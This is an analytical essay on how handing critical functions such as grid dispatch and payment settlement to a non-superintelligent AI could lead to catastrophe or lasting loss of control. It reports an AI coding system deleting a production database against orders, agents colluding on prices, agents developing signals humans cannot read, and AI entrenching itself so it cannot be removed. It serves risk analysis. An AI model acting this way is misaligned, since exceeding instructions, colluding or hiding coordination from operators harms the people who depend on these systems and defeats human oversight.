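# Which critical functions, if handed to AI, could make misalignment catastrophic without superintelligence

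## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise without anybody noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but training had taught it the wrong goal.

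Fears of catastrophe from misalignment have often assumed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A misaligned superintelligence could outwit the people who tried to stop it. But people might also give a system no cleverer than a skilled professional control over something society cannot do without, such as the power grid, the settlement of payments or military command. If that system turned out to be misaligned, it would already have the control that a hostile superintelligence would have to seize. Whether this could end in catastrophe depends at least as much on the function as on the AI.

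Delegating a function to AI means giving an AI system the authority and technical access to make decisions that take effect. A forecast that an operator weighs against other evidence, and sometimes rejects, is advice. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an operator who approves whatever the system proposes has in practice delegated the decision. Delegation is deep when AI makes the final decisions in a function and people can no longer readily check or replace it. It is broad when AI does much of the work across most of the economy and government. Arguments that humanity could lose its influence gradually, with no single disaster, depend on broad delegation. It is much less clear whether deep delegation in two or three functions would be enough.

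### Ability and access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement on how capable an AI would have to be before people lost control of it. Some writers specify superintelligence. Others put the danger at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than humans, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". Some of this disagreement may come from different assumptions about what the AI starts with.

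To do great harm, an AI with no access to anything important would have to acquire power that people have not given it, which would take many abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities such as deception, persuasion, evading oversight, telling a test from real use, and copying itself to new hardware. The AI would need several of these together, over a long period, against people who would resist once they noticed.

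Now suppose people have already installed the AI in the control room. It holds the credentials, its commands go through the normal channels, and the staff expect to see them. Most of the abilities on the list become unnecessary, or at least matter much less. The AI still has to be competent at the job, but nobody would have given it the job otherwise.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a schematic way to write this down. They express an AI system's effective power as

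$$P_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ stands for cognitive capabilities, $a$ for autonomy, $r$ for access to resources, $d$ for delegated authority, $k$ for coordination and coupling, and $\eta$ for the surrounding institutions and controls. If $F$ rises with both $\mathbf{c}$ and $d$, a system with a lot of delegated authority can reach a given level of power with less ability. That "if" is an extra assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki leave $F$ unspecified and expressly decline to assume that more of any one factor means more risk. They also warn that the importance of access does not show that moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. Somebody still has to trace the path from the AI's decisions to a permanent result, past all the safeguards.

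The trade-off has a weak point, because access gets an AI to the controls but does not obviously keep it there. A system that starts doing its job badly will attract attention, and if it is no cleverer than its operators, it may have trouble hiding the cause or talking them out of shutting it down. A superintelligence might stay in place by skill, but a lesser system could do so only if people dared not remove it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation could reach that point, keeping the formal power to shut the system down but having no acceptable way to continue an essential service afterwards. So with AI of ordinary ability, much depends on manual fallback, the ability of people to run the function without the AI, at reduced capacity if need be, except where the harm is over before anybody can react.

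The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about how far access can substitute for ability. It lists sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them, and the deployment environment as three conditions for a loss of control, and in February 2026 it judged that such scenarios would take substantially greater capabilities than models had at the time. But that judgment concerns scenarios in which an AI actively undermines oversight. The report distinguishes these from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for important functions. A misaligned system in a role that people gave it falls somewhere between the two.

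### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

"Access" is still a loose word, and Stix and colleagues break it into three parts. The deployment context is what the AI is for and the setting in which it works. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to run code. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with those affordances.

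Suppose a bakery lets an AI system look after its social media page. The login is an affordance. It lets the system read comments, but the system cannot announce a half-price sale unless the owner has also given it permission to publish. Permission without the login would not let it post either, as Stix and colleagues note in a similar example. The possible harm also depends on the context. At a bakery, the worst likely outcome of a false post is disappointed customers. At an agency that issues flood warnings, a false post by a system with the same login and permission could send a whole town onto the roads.

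An AI's task matters as well as the setting in which it is deployed. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI that only transliterates archive documents with one that works in a targeting system. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and would be likely to cascade because of complexity and short reaction times. Their main examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They advise giving an AI in such contexts only the affordances and permissions that its task strictly requires.

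They do not expect this restraint to last, because every restriction makes the system less useful and competition will push people to drop the restrictions. Society would then be in what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. They compare this to a bomb that has its wires and explosive in place and lacks only a spark. The spark could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error that involves no wrong goal, as when a rare string of characters led some older GPT models to explain the word "distribute".

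People could give AI a critical function because they misjudge it or fear falling behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI to be in many critical systems, including military ones, within a small number of years, because a country that held back would face complete dominance by its adversaries. AI could also take on critical functions through its own efforts. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that especially savvy agents will embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, which would make them harder to deactivate. But an AI that could do this would already have a fair amount of the ability that it wouldn't need if people gave it the function. For AI well short of superintelligence, human decisions therefore seem the more likely route.

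Stix and colleagues argue that once a state of vulnerability exists, most paths from it end in a loss of control, because nobody could guarantee that neither misalignment nor malfunction would ever occur. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because their definition of vulnerability already makes either one sufficient for a loss of control. The only open question is whether one occurs, and given unlimited time, almost anything with a steady risk of happening eventually will. They don't estimate how long it would take. Their argument fits a loss of control once in ten thousand years as well as one within the decade, and these call for very different policies. They do allow that good enough safeguards could hold the threat in suspension.

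### What counts as a catastrophe

Loss of control comes in degrees, and Stix and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Deviation* is harm that is small and easy to contain. An AI coding system once wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

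Stix and colleagues set the border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The upper limit of Bounded loss of control is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic loss. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, and the other four were human extinction.

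The scale has two drawbacks for judging critical functions. First, it uses the same estimate of economic loss for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues wanted to measure these separately, and they acknowledge that the two need not match. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a severe but short disaster from a milder one that is very hard to stop. Second, the Bounded category is very wide, running from the cost of a moderate storm to just short of the end of civilisation.

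Two narrower outcomes are more useful. A mass-casualty catastrophe is an event that kills more than a million people. A lasting loss of control means that people can no longer correct or remove AI systems that hold decisive power, and have no clear way to regain that ability. Either can happen without the other. An AI's error could kill two million people while the survivors are still able to switch it off. An entrenched AI could leave everyone alive, and even prosperous, but unable to correct or remove it.

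The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) rightly bases response planning on the difference between costly and impossible. If people know how to take a function back but doing so would be ruinously expensive, they have not suffered a lasting loss of control. Lasting loss of control is a weaker condition than the "permanent human disempowerment" that Sienicki and Sienicki define, which requires that there never again be a realistic means of recovery, something nobody living through the situation could be sure of.

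Financial loss is a poor threshold for catastrophe, because single hurricanes have caused more than $100 billion in damage. NOAA's *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, a table from the US ocean and weather agency, puts the cost at the time at $125 billion each for Katrina in 2005 and Harvey in 2017, and $111.8 billion for Ian in 2022. Adjusted for inflation, Maria also passes $100 billion. Financial losses also don't track deaths. Harvey cost more than Maria, which struck in the same season, but NOAA's *Hurricane Costs* lists Maria as the deadliest of that year's three major storms, with over 2,900 dead. All the billion-dollar hurricanes that hit the United States between 1980 and August 2023 did more than $1.3 trillion of damage and killed 6,890 people, less than one per cent of the deaths in a mass-casualty catastrophe.

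### What makes a function a chokepoint

Most jobs that people might give to an AI could lead to neither outcome, however badly it did them. The candidates are chokepoints, a term with a history in political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman explain how some states can use global economic networks to coerce others. These networks consist of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Some nodes tend to gain far more ties than others, because newcomers connect to nodes that already have many, a service gains value with every user who joins, and the operators of central nodes learn more than others do. Eventually most of the traffic flows through a few hubs.

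Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. Roughly 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A state with authority over a hub like this can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

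Heavy traffic gives someone that power only if users also have no easy alternative. A rival to an established hub has to persuade many users to move together, so a better service is not enough. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers because buyers can go elsewhere, and they claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. A chokepoint function, then, is an activity on which many others depend and which has no quick substitute, where "quick" is relative to how long people can do without it. A replacement that takes a month would be quick enough for most services but far too slow for drinking water.

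The theory is about states, so it needs some adjustment for AI. To exploit a hub, a government needs legal authority over it and institutions that can use it. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could collect information from the internet's hubs but lacked the domestic institutions to require them to exclude other countries. An AI with the right permissions would already be operating the hub, so it wouldn't need to compel anyone. But it would have no police, courts or army to support it when people tried to retake the hub, unless it controlled those too.

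### Five questions for each function

Being a chokepoint makes a function a candidate and settles little else. The rest depends on particulars, which five questions bring out.

1. *Which decisions does the function consist of, and which does AI make today?* A single function can contain thousands of decisions, some of which take effect in milliseconds and some of which committees argue over for a year. An AI that forecasts demand and an AI that opens switches are both "in the grid".
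2. *What could a misaligned but not superintelligent AI do with them?* The answer has to stay within the affordances and permissions that such a system would plausibly have, and within the abilities of skilled people.
3. *How bad would the harm be, and how fast?* A million deaths is the yardstick for severity. Speed matters separately, because slow harm gives people a chance to notice and step in.
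4. *How soon could people take over?* This is the test of manual fallback. It takes trained staff and working equipment, and also somebody with the authority and the nerve to order the switch.
5. *Does control of it bring control of anything else?* A function can be deadly when it fails and still give an AI no hold over anything beyond it. Another might kill nobody directly and yet provide the money, computing power or weapons with which to keep people from taking back the rest.

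## Running the electric power grid

Nearly every other function that people might hand to AI runs on electricity. The grid's fastest decisions have been automated for decades, but very little of this automation is AI in the modern sense. Most of it consists of fixed rules and control loops that engineers can write down and test. People still make some of the grid's decisions, and an AI could take those over.

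### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores little energy compared with what flows through it, so power stations have to produce, moment by moment, almost exactly what customers use. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether they are keeping up. It should be 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and the large conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, these generators make up the difference out of the energy of their own rotation, and slow down. The frequency then starts to fall at a rate of about

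$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power, $S$ the total capacity of the generators running, and $H$ the number of seconds for which they could deliver full output from their rotation alone. Suppose generators with a capacity of 60 gigawatts and an $H$ of four seconds suddenly lose 2.7 gigawatts of supply. The frequency starts dropping by about a third of a hertz per second. In Texas, equipment begins to cut off customers automatically at 59.3 hertz, which at that rate is two seconds away. Nobody in a control room can do anything useful in two seconds.

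The first responses are therefore automatic. Governors, the devices that regulate a generator's speed, sense the drop and let in more steam, water or gas. This stops the fall within seconds but leaves the frequency a little low. A central computer then corrects the remainder through automatic generation control. Every few seconds it calculates the "area control error", which measures how far one operator's area is out of balance:

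$$\text{ACE} = (P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) - 10B\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

The first bracket is the power flowing out of the area minus the amount agreed with its neighbours. $B$, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, sets how much the area should contribute when the frequency drifts. If the result is negative, the area is producing too little, and the computer signals selected plants to raise their output.

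In the organised US markets, another program recalculates the whole dispatch about every five minutes, looking for the cheapest combination of plants that can meet demand without overloading any line. Operators set its limits and can override it. The limits include a safety margin because operators must run the grid so that losing any one line, transformer or generator will not set off further failures. Engineers call this rule the N−1 criterion. Software simulates the possible losses one after another, and if one of them would overload other equipment, an operator has to decide how to respond. Operators usually shift generation from one plant to another, and disconnect customers only as a last resort.

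Protective relays are local devices that detect a fault and open a circuit breaker, typically within a tenth of a second, without waiting for the control room. They can make a blackout spread, because the power that flowed through a disconnected line moves to other lines and may overload them. But they also keep equipment from burning out, which is the main reason most blackouts end within days.

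If the whole grid goes dead, operators have to perform a black start. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so the operators begin with a few that don't, often hydroelectric plants or small gas turbines. They use these to energise a line to a larger station, then connect customers in small blocks to keep the frequency stable. They build up several separate islands of supply before joining them, coordinating much of the process by telephone.

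| Step | Time available | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | Seconds | Automatic |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Automatic |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | A program, within limits that operators set |
| Planning for a single loss | Minutes to half an hour | Software finds the problem, operators choose the remedy |
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | Automatic, with settings that engineers chose |
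| Disconnecting customers | Seconds or minutes | Automatic at very low frequency, otherwise operators |
| Black start | Hours to days | Operators, following a written plan |

Control of the US power grid is divided among many sites. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) puts the number of transmission control centres at about 140, counting backups. Organisations called reliability coordinators have the final authority over reliability. An AI that ran one control centre would control only a region of the country.

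### What AI does in control rooms now

In 2024, the power industry was mostly assessing AI. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper that year on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper noted decades of earlier research, a sudden surge of new products, and an increasingly complex power system. PJM, the largest US grid operator, was also running trials, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that the technology's potential was enormous but would take time to realise.

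The uses that followed were modest. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools in use at the Texas grid operator, which manages 90 per cent of the state's load. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers who can vary their use. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update hourly. A third tool, still in development in August 2025, was meant to catch faulty data going into the dispatch program. ERCOT was using fixed rules for this, and some faults could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT listed language models that recommend emergency actions, such as disconnecting customers, only as a possible future use.

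Researchers have gone further than operators. NREL, a US national laboratory, built eGridGPT, which it called the first research effort to apply large language models to decisions in the grid control room. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows a later tool from the same project that interprets alarms using a model run on local computers. Its stated role is still to assist the operator. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes AI agents that connect the separate simulations control-room staff depend on, each of which normally requires its own software and expertise.

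The California grid operator, CAISO, has brought agents closest to real operations. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) called CAISO's pilot the first by a US grid operator. The pilot covered outage management, the slow, text-heavy work of reviewing requests to take equipment out of service. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the agents plan and carry out multi-step analyses, then make recommendations to operators in real time. Most earlier tools in the energy sector only made forecasts. A CAISO executive quoted by the American Public Power Association hoped the system would improve operators' awareness of the grid and free up their time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), an account of an industry panel by the vendor, OATI, warns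 that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage.

None of these systems, as their makers and users describe them, operates the high-voltage grid without a person. But public descriptions may be incomplete, and even regulators seem unsure which AI systems utilities use. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for it. Although the headline calls this an audit, the commission has so far only asked for information. The order suggests that the commission had no complete list of its own. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will now have to report twice a year.

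The known uses of AI in New York are mostly routine, such as predicting outages, finding spare capacity for large new customers, and searching drone pictures for trees that threaten power lines. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's coverage, describes similar uses across the industry, with deep learning applied to forecasting, tree trimming and managing customers' demand. Errors in a tree-trimming model could still be serious, since the blackout of 2003 began with untrimmed trees.

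The clearest official advice on how much control to give AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote it with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, partly because these models can make things up and partly because AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself.

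In that sentence, the agencies use "safety" only to mean preventing physical harm to people and property. Making sure a relay opens when it should is plainly a safety decision, but choosing the cheapest mix of power plants may not be. The agencies' other advice is broader. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They also prefer sending data out to the AI, so that it needs no lasting access to the control network.

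This guidance is advisory and allows some exceptions. The agencies note that some modern local controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state. These models are very different from a language model that runs a control centre, but their use shows that the distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts is already unclear at the lowest level of the system.

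A human in the loop may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical transmission operator who receives an unsafe recommendation during an emergency. Short of time and tired of alarms, the operator accepts it because it looks like correct procedure. Something similar has happened with software much simpler than AI.

### Three blackouts

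Shortly after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout that followed found that operators didn't know this for over an hour. They saw no new alarms and assumed nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to report odd readings, but the operators discounted them. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again. Just before 4:06 another important line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread to eight US states and Ontario.

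The task force calculated that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. They had the authority and the equipment to do this, but they didn't know they needed to. An AI that sorts and summarises alarms could leave operators in the same position, even though its role appears only advisory. If it wrongly leaves out a warning, it can disable human control as effectively as a system with authority over the breakers, at least until the operators learn of the problem another way.

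In Texas in February 2021, the operators knew what was happening. Extreme cold froze equipment at power stations and gas facilities as demand for heating soared. Federal regulators and NERC found that freezing and fuel problems caused most of the generator failures. Some of the power cuts then hit gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. Shortly before two in the morning on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 hertz. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes at that level many of the remaining generators would have disconnected to prevent damage. ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by 20,000 megawatts, and the grid did not collapse. ERCOT's chief executive said afterwards that a complete collapse could have left the state without power for months.

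Cutting off millions of people in freezing weather was terrible but correct, because waiting another five minutes might have brought down the whole system. An AI in charge of that decision could have killed people either by refusing to disconnect anyone or by disconnecting them too readily. A person who wanted to overrule it would have had only minutes to work out which error it was making.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left operators even less time to react. Voltage rose too high in southern Spain, and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. According to ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, less than half a minute passed between the first large loss of generation and the collapse of both countries' mainland grids. People would have had to act beforehand, by having enough plants ready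 to hold the voltage down. Restoration went comparatively well. Using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, operators had re-energised the Portuguese transmission grid by midnight or soon after, and the Spanish one by about four in the morning.

| Blackout | Main cause | People affected | Deaths | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Northeast and Ontario, 2003 | Lines touching trees while alarms were out | About 50 million | About 90 in New York City, by one estimate | Up to four days in parts of the US, longer for full supply in Ontario |
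| Texas, 2021 | Frozen power stations and gas supply | More than 4.5 million | 246 in the state's count, perhaps 700 | Up to four days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Excessive voltage and cascading disconnections | More than 50 million | At least eight, in press reports | About 12 to 16 hours |

Deaths are harder to establish than the other figures. The 2003 estimate comes from Anderson and Bell (2012), who compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected for that time of year. The Texas count covers the whole winter storm, including road accidents, while the higher figure comes from a BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths, which gave a range of roughly 400 to 1,000. Even the highest of these numbers is about a thousandth of a mass-casualty catastrophe. The harm also depends heavily on circumstances. About ten times as many people lost power in Spain and Portugal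 as in Texas, but it was a mild spring day and power was back by morning.

### What a misaligned system could do

Suppose a control centre ignores the official advice and lets an AI set the dispatch and choose the remedies for possible failures, while the operators approve whatever it proposes. The AI could cause a blackout without aiming to. It might have learned from many uneventful years that spare capacity is a waste of money, much as the agent in the coin experiment learned to go to the wrong place. It would then save a little money every ordinary day by keeping too little capacity in reserve. ERCOT's experience with faulty dispatch data suggests that people can overlook errors for months if the errors affect only prices. This error would become apparent in the first severe cold spell, when the grid would lack the reserves it needed.

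An AI that tried to cause a blackout could probably do so in the area it controlled, since a malicious human operator could too. It would have trouble doing much more, because neighbouring control centres would see the disturbance and relays would disconnect equipment before it was seriously damaged. The relays would only provide this protection if the AI had no authority over them, which is a good practical reason to follow the agencies' advice on safety decisions, besides the unreliability of language models. An AI could cause wider damage if many control centres relied on the same supplier, or if it broke into systems it hadn't been given access to. But a misaligned AI with extensive authority in only one control centre would most likely cause no more than a regional blackout.

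Problems could also arise without any individual AI having a wrong goal. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) consider a future grid full of AI agents that manage homes, trade electricity, allocate reserves and relieve congestion on the lines. Each home has an agent that tries to lower the home's electricity bill. Other agents combine thousands of homes into "virtual power plants" and sell their flexibility to the grid. The scenarios are thought experiments that have not been simulated, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that control centres today rely mainly on human operators.

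In one scenario, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy power. The price rises a little, other agents follow the trend, and news of the rise attracts more buyers until the market crashes. In another, competing agents learn that they all earn more if each matches the others' price increases, so they form something like a cartel without communicating. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of electric-vehicle charging in which learning agents reached a moderate level of such collusion. In a third scenario, some agents follow trends, some bet against them, and others send misleading signals, so the market swings unpredictably between bubbles and crashes.

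These outcomes would be expensive, but a price crash does not by itself cause a blackout. The market sets the schedule, while governors, automatic generation control and relays respond to the physical state of the grid. A market failure could black out a region only if it produced schedules so bad that reserves could not cover the difference, and operators failed to step in. Darius and colleagues do not work out how likely that is.

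Their fourth scenario concerns control more directly. Agents that have to coordinate may develop their own signals, which people cannot read, and operators might accept this because it works. In one experiment that Darius and colleagues describe, agents learned to communicate only when necessary, which cut their messages by 30 to 40 per cent while keeping voltage at least as steady as before. But an arrangement tuned to normal conditions could break down in unusual ones, and the engineers would not know where to look for the fault. The scenario then moves to manipulation, loss of cooperation and a cascading blackout. Research supports most of the separate steps, but nobody has observed the whole chain, and much of the later part depends on an outside attacker and so has little to do with misalignment. A better-supported point is that testing each agent by itself would not show whether a grid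 run by thousands of them was safe.

After any of these failures, people would have to run the grid without the AI, which they could still do today. When a cyberattack cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The utilities kept working partly by hand for some time afterwards. This was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and staff knew how to use them. CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose those skills. The skills needed for a black start are especially at risk, because operators almost never perform a real one and can learn it only through drills.

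For the same reason, control of the grid would give an AI only limited power over society. It could threaten to cut off a city, which might gain it some time. But it could not stop a crew from driving to a substation and working the switches by hand, and the data centres it runs on need electricity too. For people to lose control lastingly, the AI would have to keep them away from the switches, or the grid would have to be so complicated that nobody could run it without AI, even at reduced capacity.

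### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

According to a much-repeated claim, a year-long nationwide blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of the US population. If this were even roughly right, no other critical function would be comparable to the grid. The claim goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing with William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat from electromagnetic pulse. Representative Roscoe Bartlett mentioned a forthcoming novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which about nine in ten Americans die within a year. Graham replied that this was in the correct range, reasoning that a basically rural economy could probably support some 30 million people, about a tenth of the population at the time.

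That is nearly the whole basis for the number. No model of food supply, water, disease or migration supports it. It also rests on the assumptions that people would repair nothing important for a year, and that a population that still had its vehicles, tools and knowledge could do no better than nineteenth-century farmers. The commission was considering an event that would damage many kinds of electronics, so even a sound estimate would not apply to the loss of the grid alone.

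The one real case of a blackout on this timescale followed Hurricane Maria, which destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. The last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, or 0.09 per cent of a population of about 3.3 million. The same rate in a country of 340 million would mean about 300,000 deaths.

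This comparison could overstate or understate the deaths from a national blackout. The storm itself killed some of these people, and many customers had their power back long before the eleven months were over. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and a country that had lost its entire grid could expect far less help in proportion to its size. Water and sewage pumps would stop once their backup fuel ran out, and so would the refineries and filling stations that might have supplied more. A death rate only about three times Puerto Rico's would kill a million people. So even if the figure of 90 per cent is close to worthless, a year-long national blackout could quite easily be a mass-casualty catastrophe.

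The length of the blackout is more doubtful. The three blackouts described above ended within days because most of the equipment survived. To keep the power off across a continent for a year, an AI would have to destroy a great deal of equipment, especially large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and often take more than a year to deliver, or keep human crews from restarting an intact grid month after month. Dispatching power badly would not destroy that much equipment unless the AI also defeated the protective equipment in many regions at once.

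### Why electricity's price understates its importance

Economists have a different way of measuring what a function is worth, and it gives a strangely reassuring answer for electricity. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small change in the productivity of one industry affects total output in proportion to that industry's sales:

$$d\ln Y = \lambda_i \, d\ln A_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{sales of industry } i}{\text{GDP}}$$

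Here $Y$ is total output and $A_i$ is the productivity of industry $i$. If electricity's sales amount to 4 per cent of GDP, a 1 per cent fall in its productivity lowers GDP by 0.04 per cent. The same fall in any business with the same sales, such as a supermarket chain, would lower GDP by the same amount.

This is correct for small changes and badly wrong for large ones, as Baqaee and Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). The weight $\lambda_i$ does not stay fixed while the shock grows. To a second approximation,

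$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda_i\, \Delta \ln A_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{d\ln A_i}\,(\Delta \ln A_i)^2$$

If buyers can easily switch to something else, their spending on the scarce good stays constant or falls, and the second term adds no damage. If they can't, they bid up its price and its share of spending rises, so each further loss does more damage than the last. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that such effects roughly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

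For something as drastic as a blackout it is better to use an exact formula than an approximation. Suppose that electricity makes up 4 per cent of costs, that all other inputs stay the same, and that the supply of electricity falls to a fraction $e$ of its normal level. Economists measure how easily other inputs can replace it by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Output relative to normal is then

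$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[0.96 + 0.04\, e^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma$ equals 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas case, $Y/Y_0 = e^{0.04}$, in which other inputs can replace electricity fairly easily. A 90 per cent cut in supply means $e = 0.1$, so output falls to $0.1^{0.04} = 0.91$ of normal, a loss of about 9 per cent. When the elasticity $\sigma$ is 0.2, hardly anything can replace electricity. The exponent inside the bracket is then −4, the bracket equals $0.96 + 0.04 \times 10{,}000 \approx 401$, and the same cut reduces output to $401^{-1/4} = 0.22$ of normal, a loss of about 78 per cent.

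| Cut in electricity supply | Loss of output, $\sigma = 1$ | Loss of output, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Loss of output, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 26% | 78% |

The danger is easy to overlook because the three economies behave almost identically in a small shortage (top row), so experience with small shortages is very little help in predicting the effects of a large one. A company deciding whether to let an AI run part of the grid will normally compare the savings with the cost of the failures it has seen, all of which were small shortages.

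The elasticity also depends on how long the blackout lasts. In the first hours a factory has no substitute for electricity, while over several months it may find generators, move its work elsewhere or change its methods. The lowest values of $\sigma$ therefore apply to short blackouts, which do limited harm because they end. The formula also assumes that the remaining tenth of the supply goes where it is worth most, but in Texas many utilities could not even rotate the outages among their customers, because so many circuits served hospitals and other critical users they had to keep connected.

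Economic output is a poor guide to how many people a blackout would kill. These calculations include water treatment and insulin refrigeration only at their market price, which is low because both are usually plentiful.

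## Clearing trades and settling payments

Two firms that agree on a trade may wait months to complete it, and either could go bankrupt in the meantime. Clearing houses, also called central counterparties, manage this risk. In its 2021 decision *Warning and administrative fine*, Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, says a clearing house acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. If a wind farm agrees to sell a factory next year's electricity at €40 a megawatt-hour, the clearing house replaces their contract with two of its own, buying from the wind farm and selling to the factory. Its loss on one contract always equals its gain on the other, so changes in the electricity price don't affect it as long as both sides pay.

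The clearing house collects collateral called margin to make sure that both sides can pay. If the price rises to €45, the wind farm must pay €5 for each megawatt-hour, which the clearing house passes to the factory. If the wind farm can't pay, the clearing house still owes the factory and must find someone else to take over the wind farm's side. That can take a few days, and prices may keep moving in the meantime, so each side also pays initial margin at the start to cover the clearing house's possible loss. The size of this payment depends on a guess about how far prices could move.

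Clearing houses and ordinary banks both depend on payment systems run by central banks. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the money can move between the accounts that the two banks hold at the central bank. In "real-time gross settlement", each payment goes through separately, in full, and is final at once, so the recipient can immediately pass the money on. The euro area's system is called T2, and most currencies have only one or two like it. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that T2 handles about 431,000 euro payments a day, worth €1.93 trillion in total. At that rate, it handles a sum equal to the euro area's annual GDP in about eight days. T2 is a clear chokepoint because 14 clearing houses and 31 retail payment systems settle through it.

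### Who pays when a trader can't

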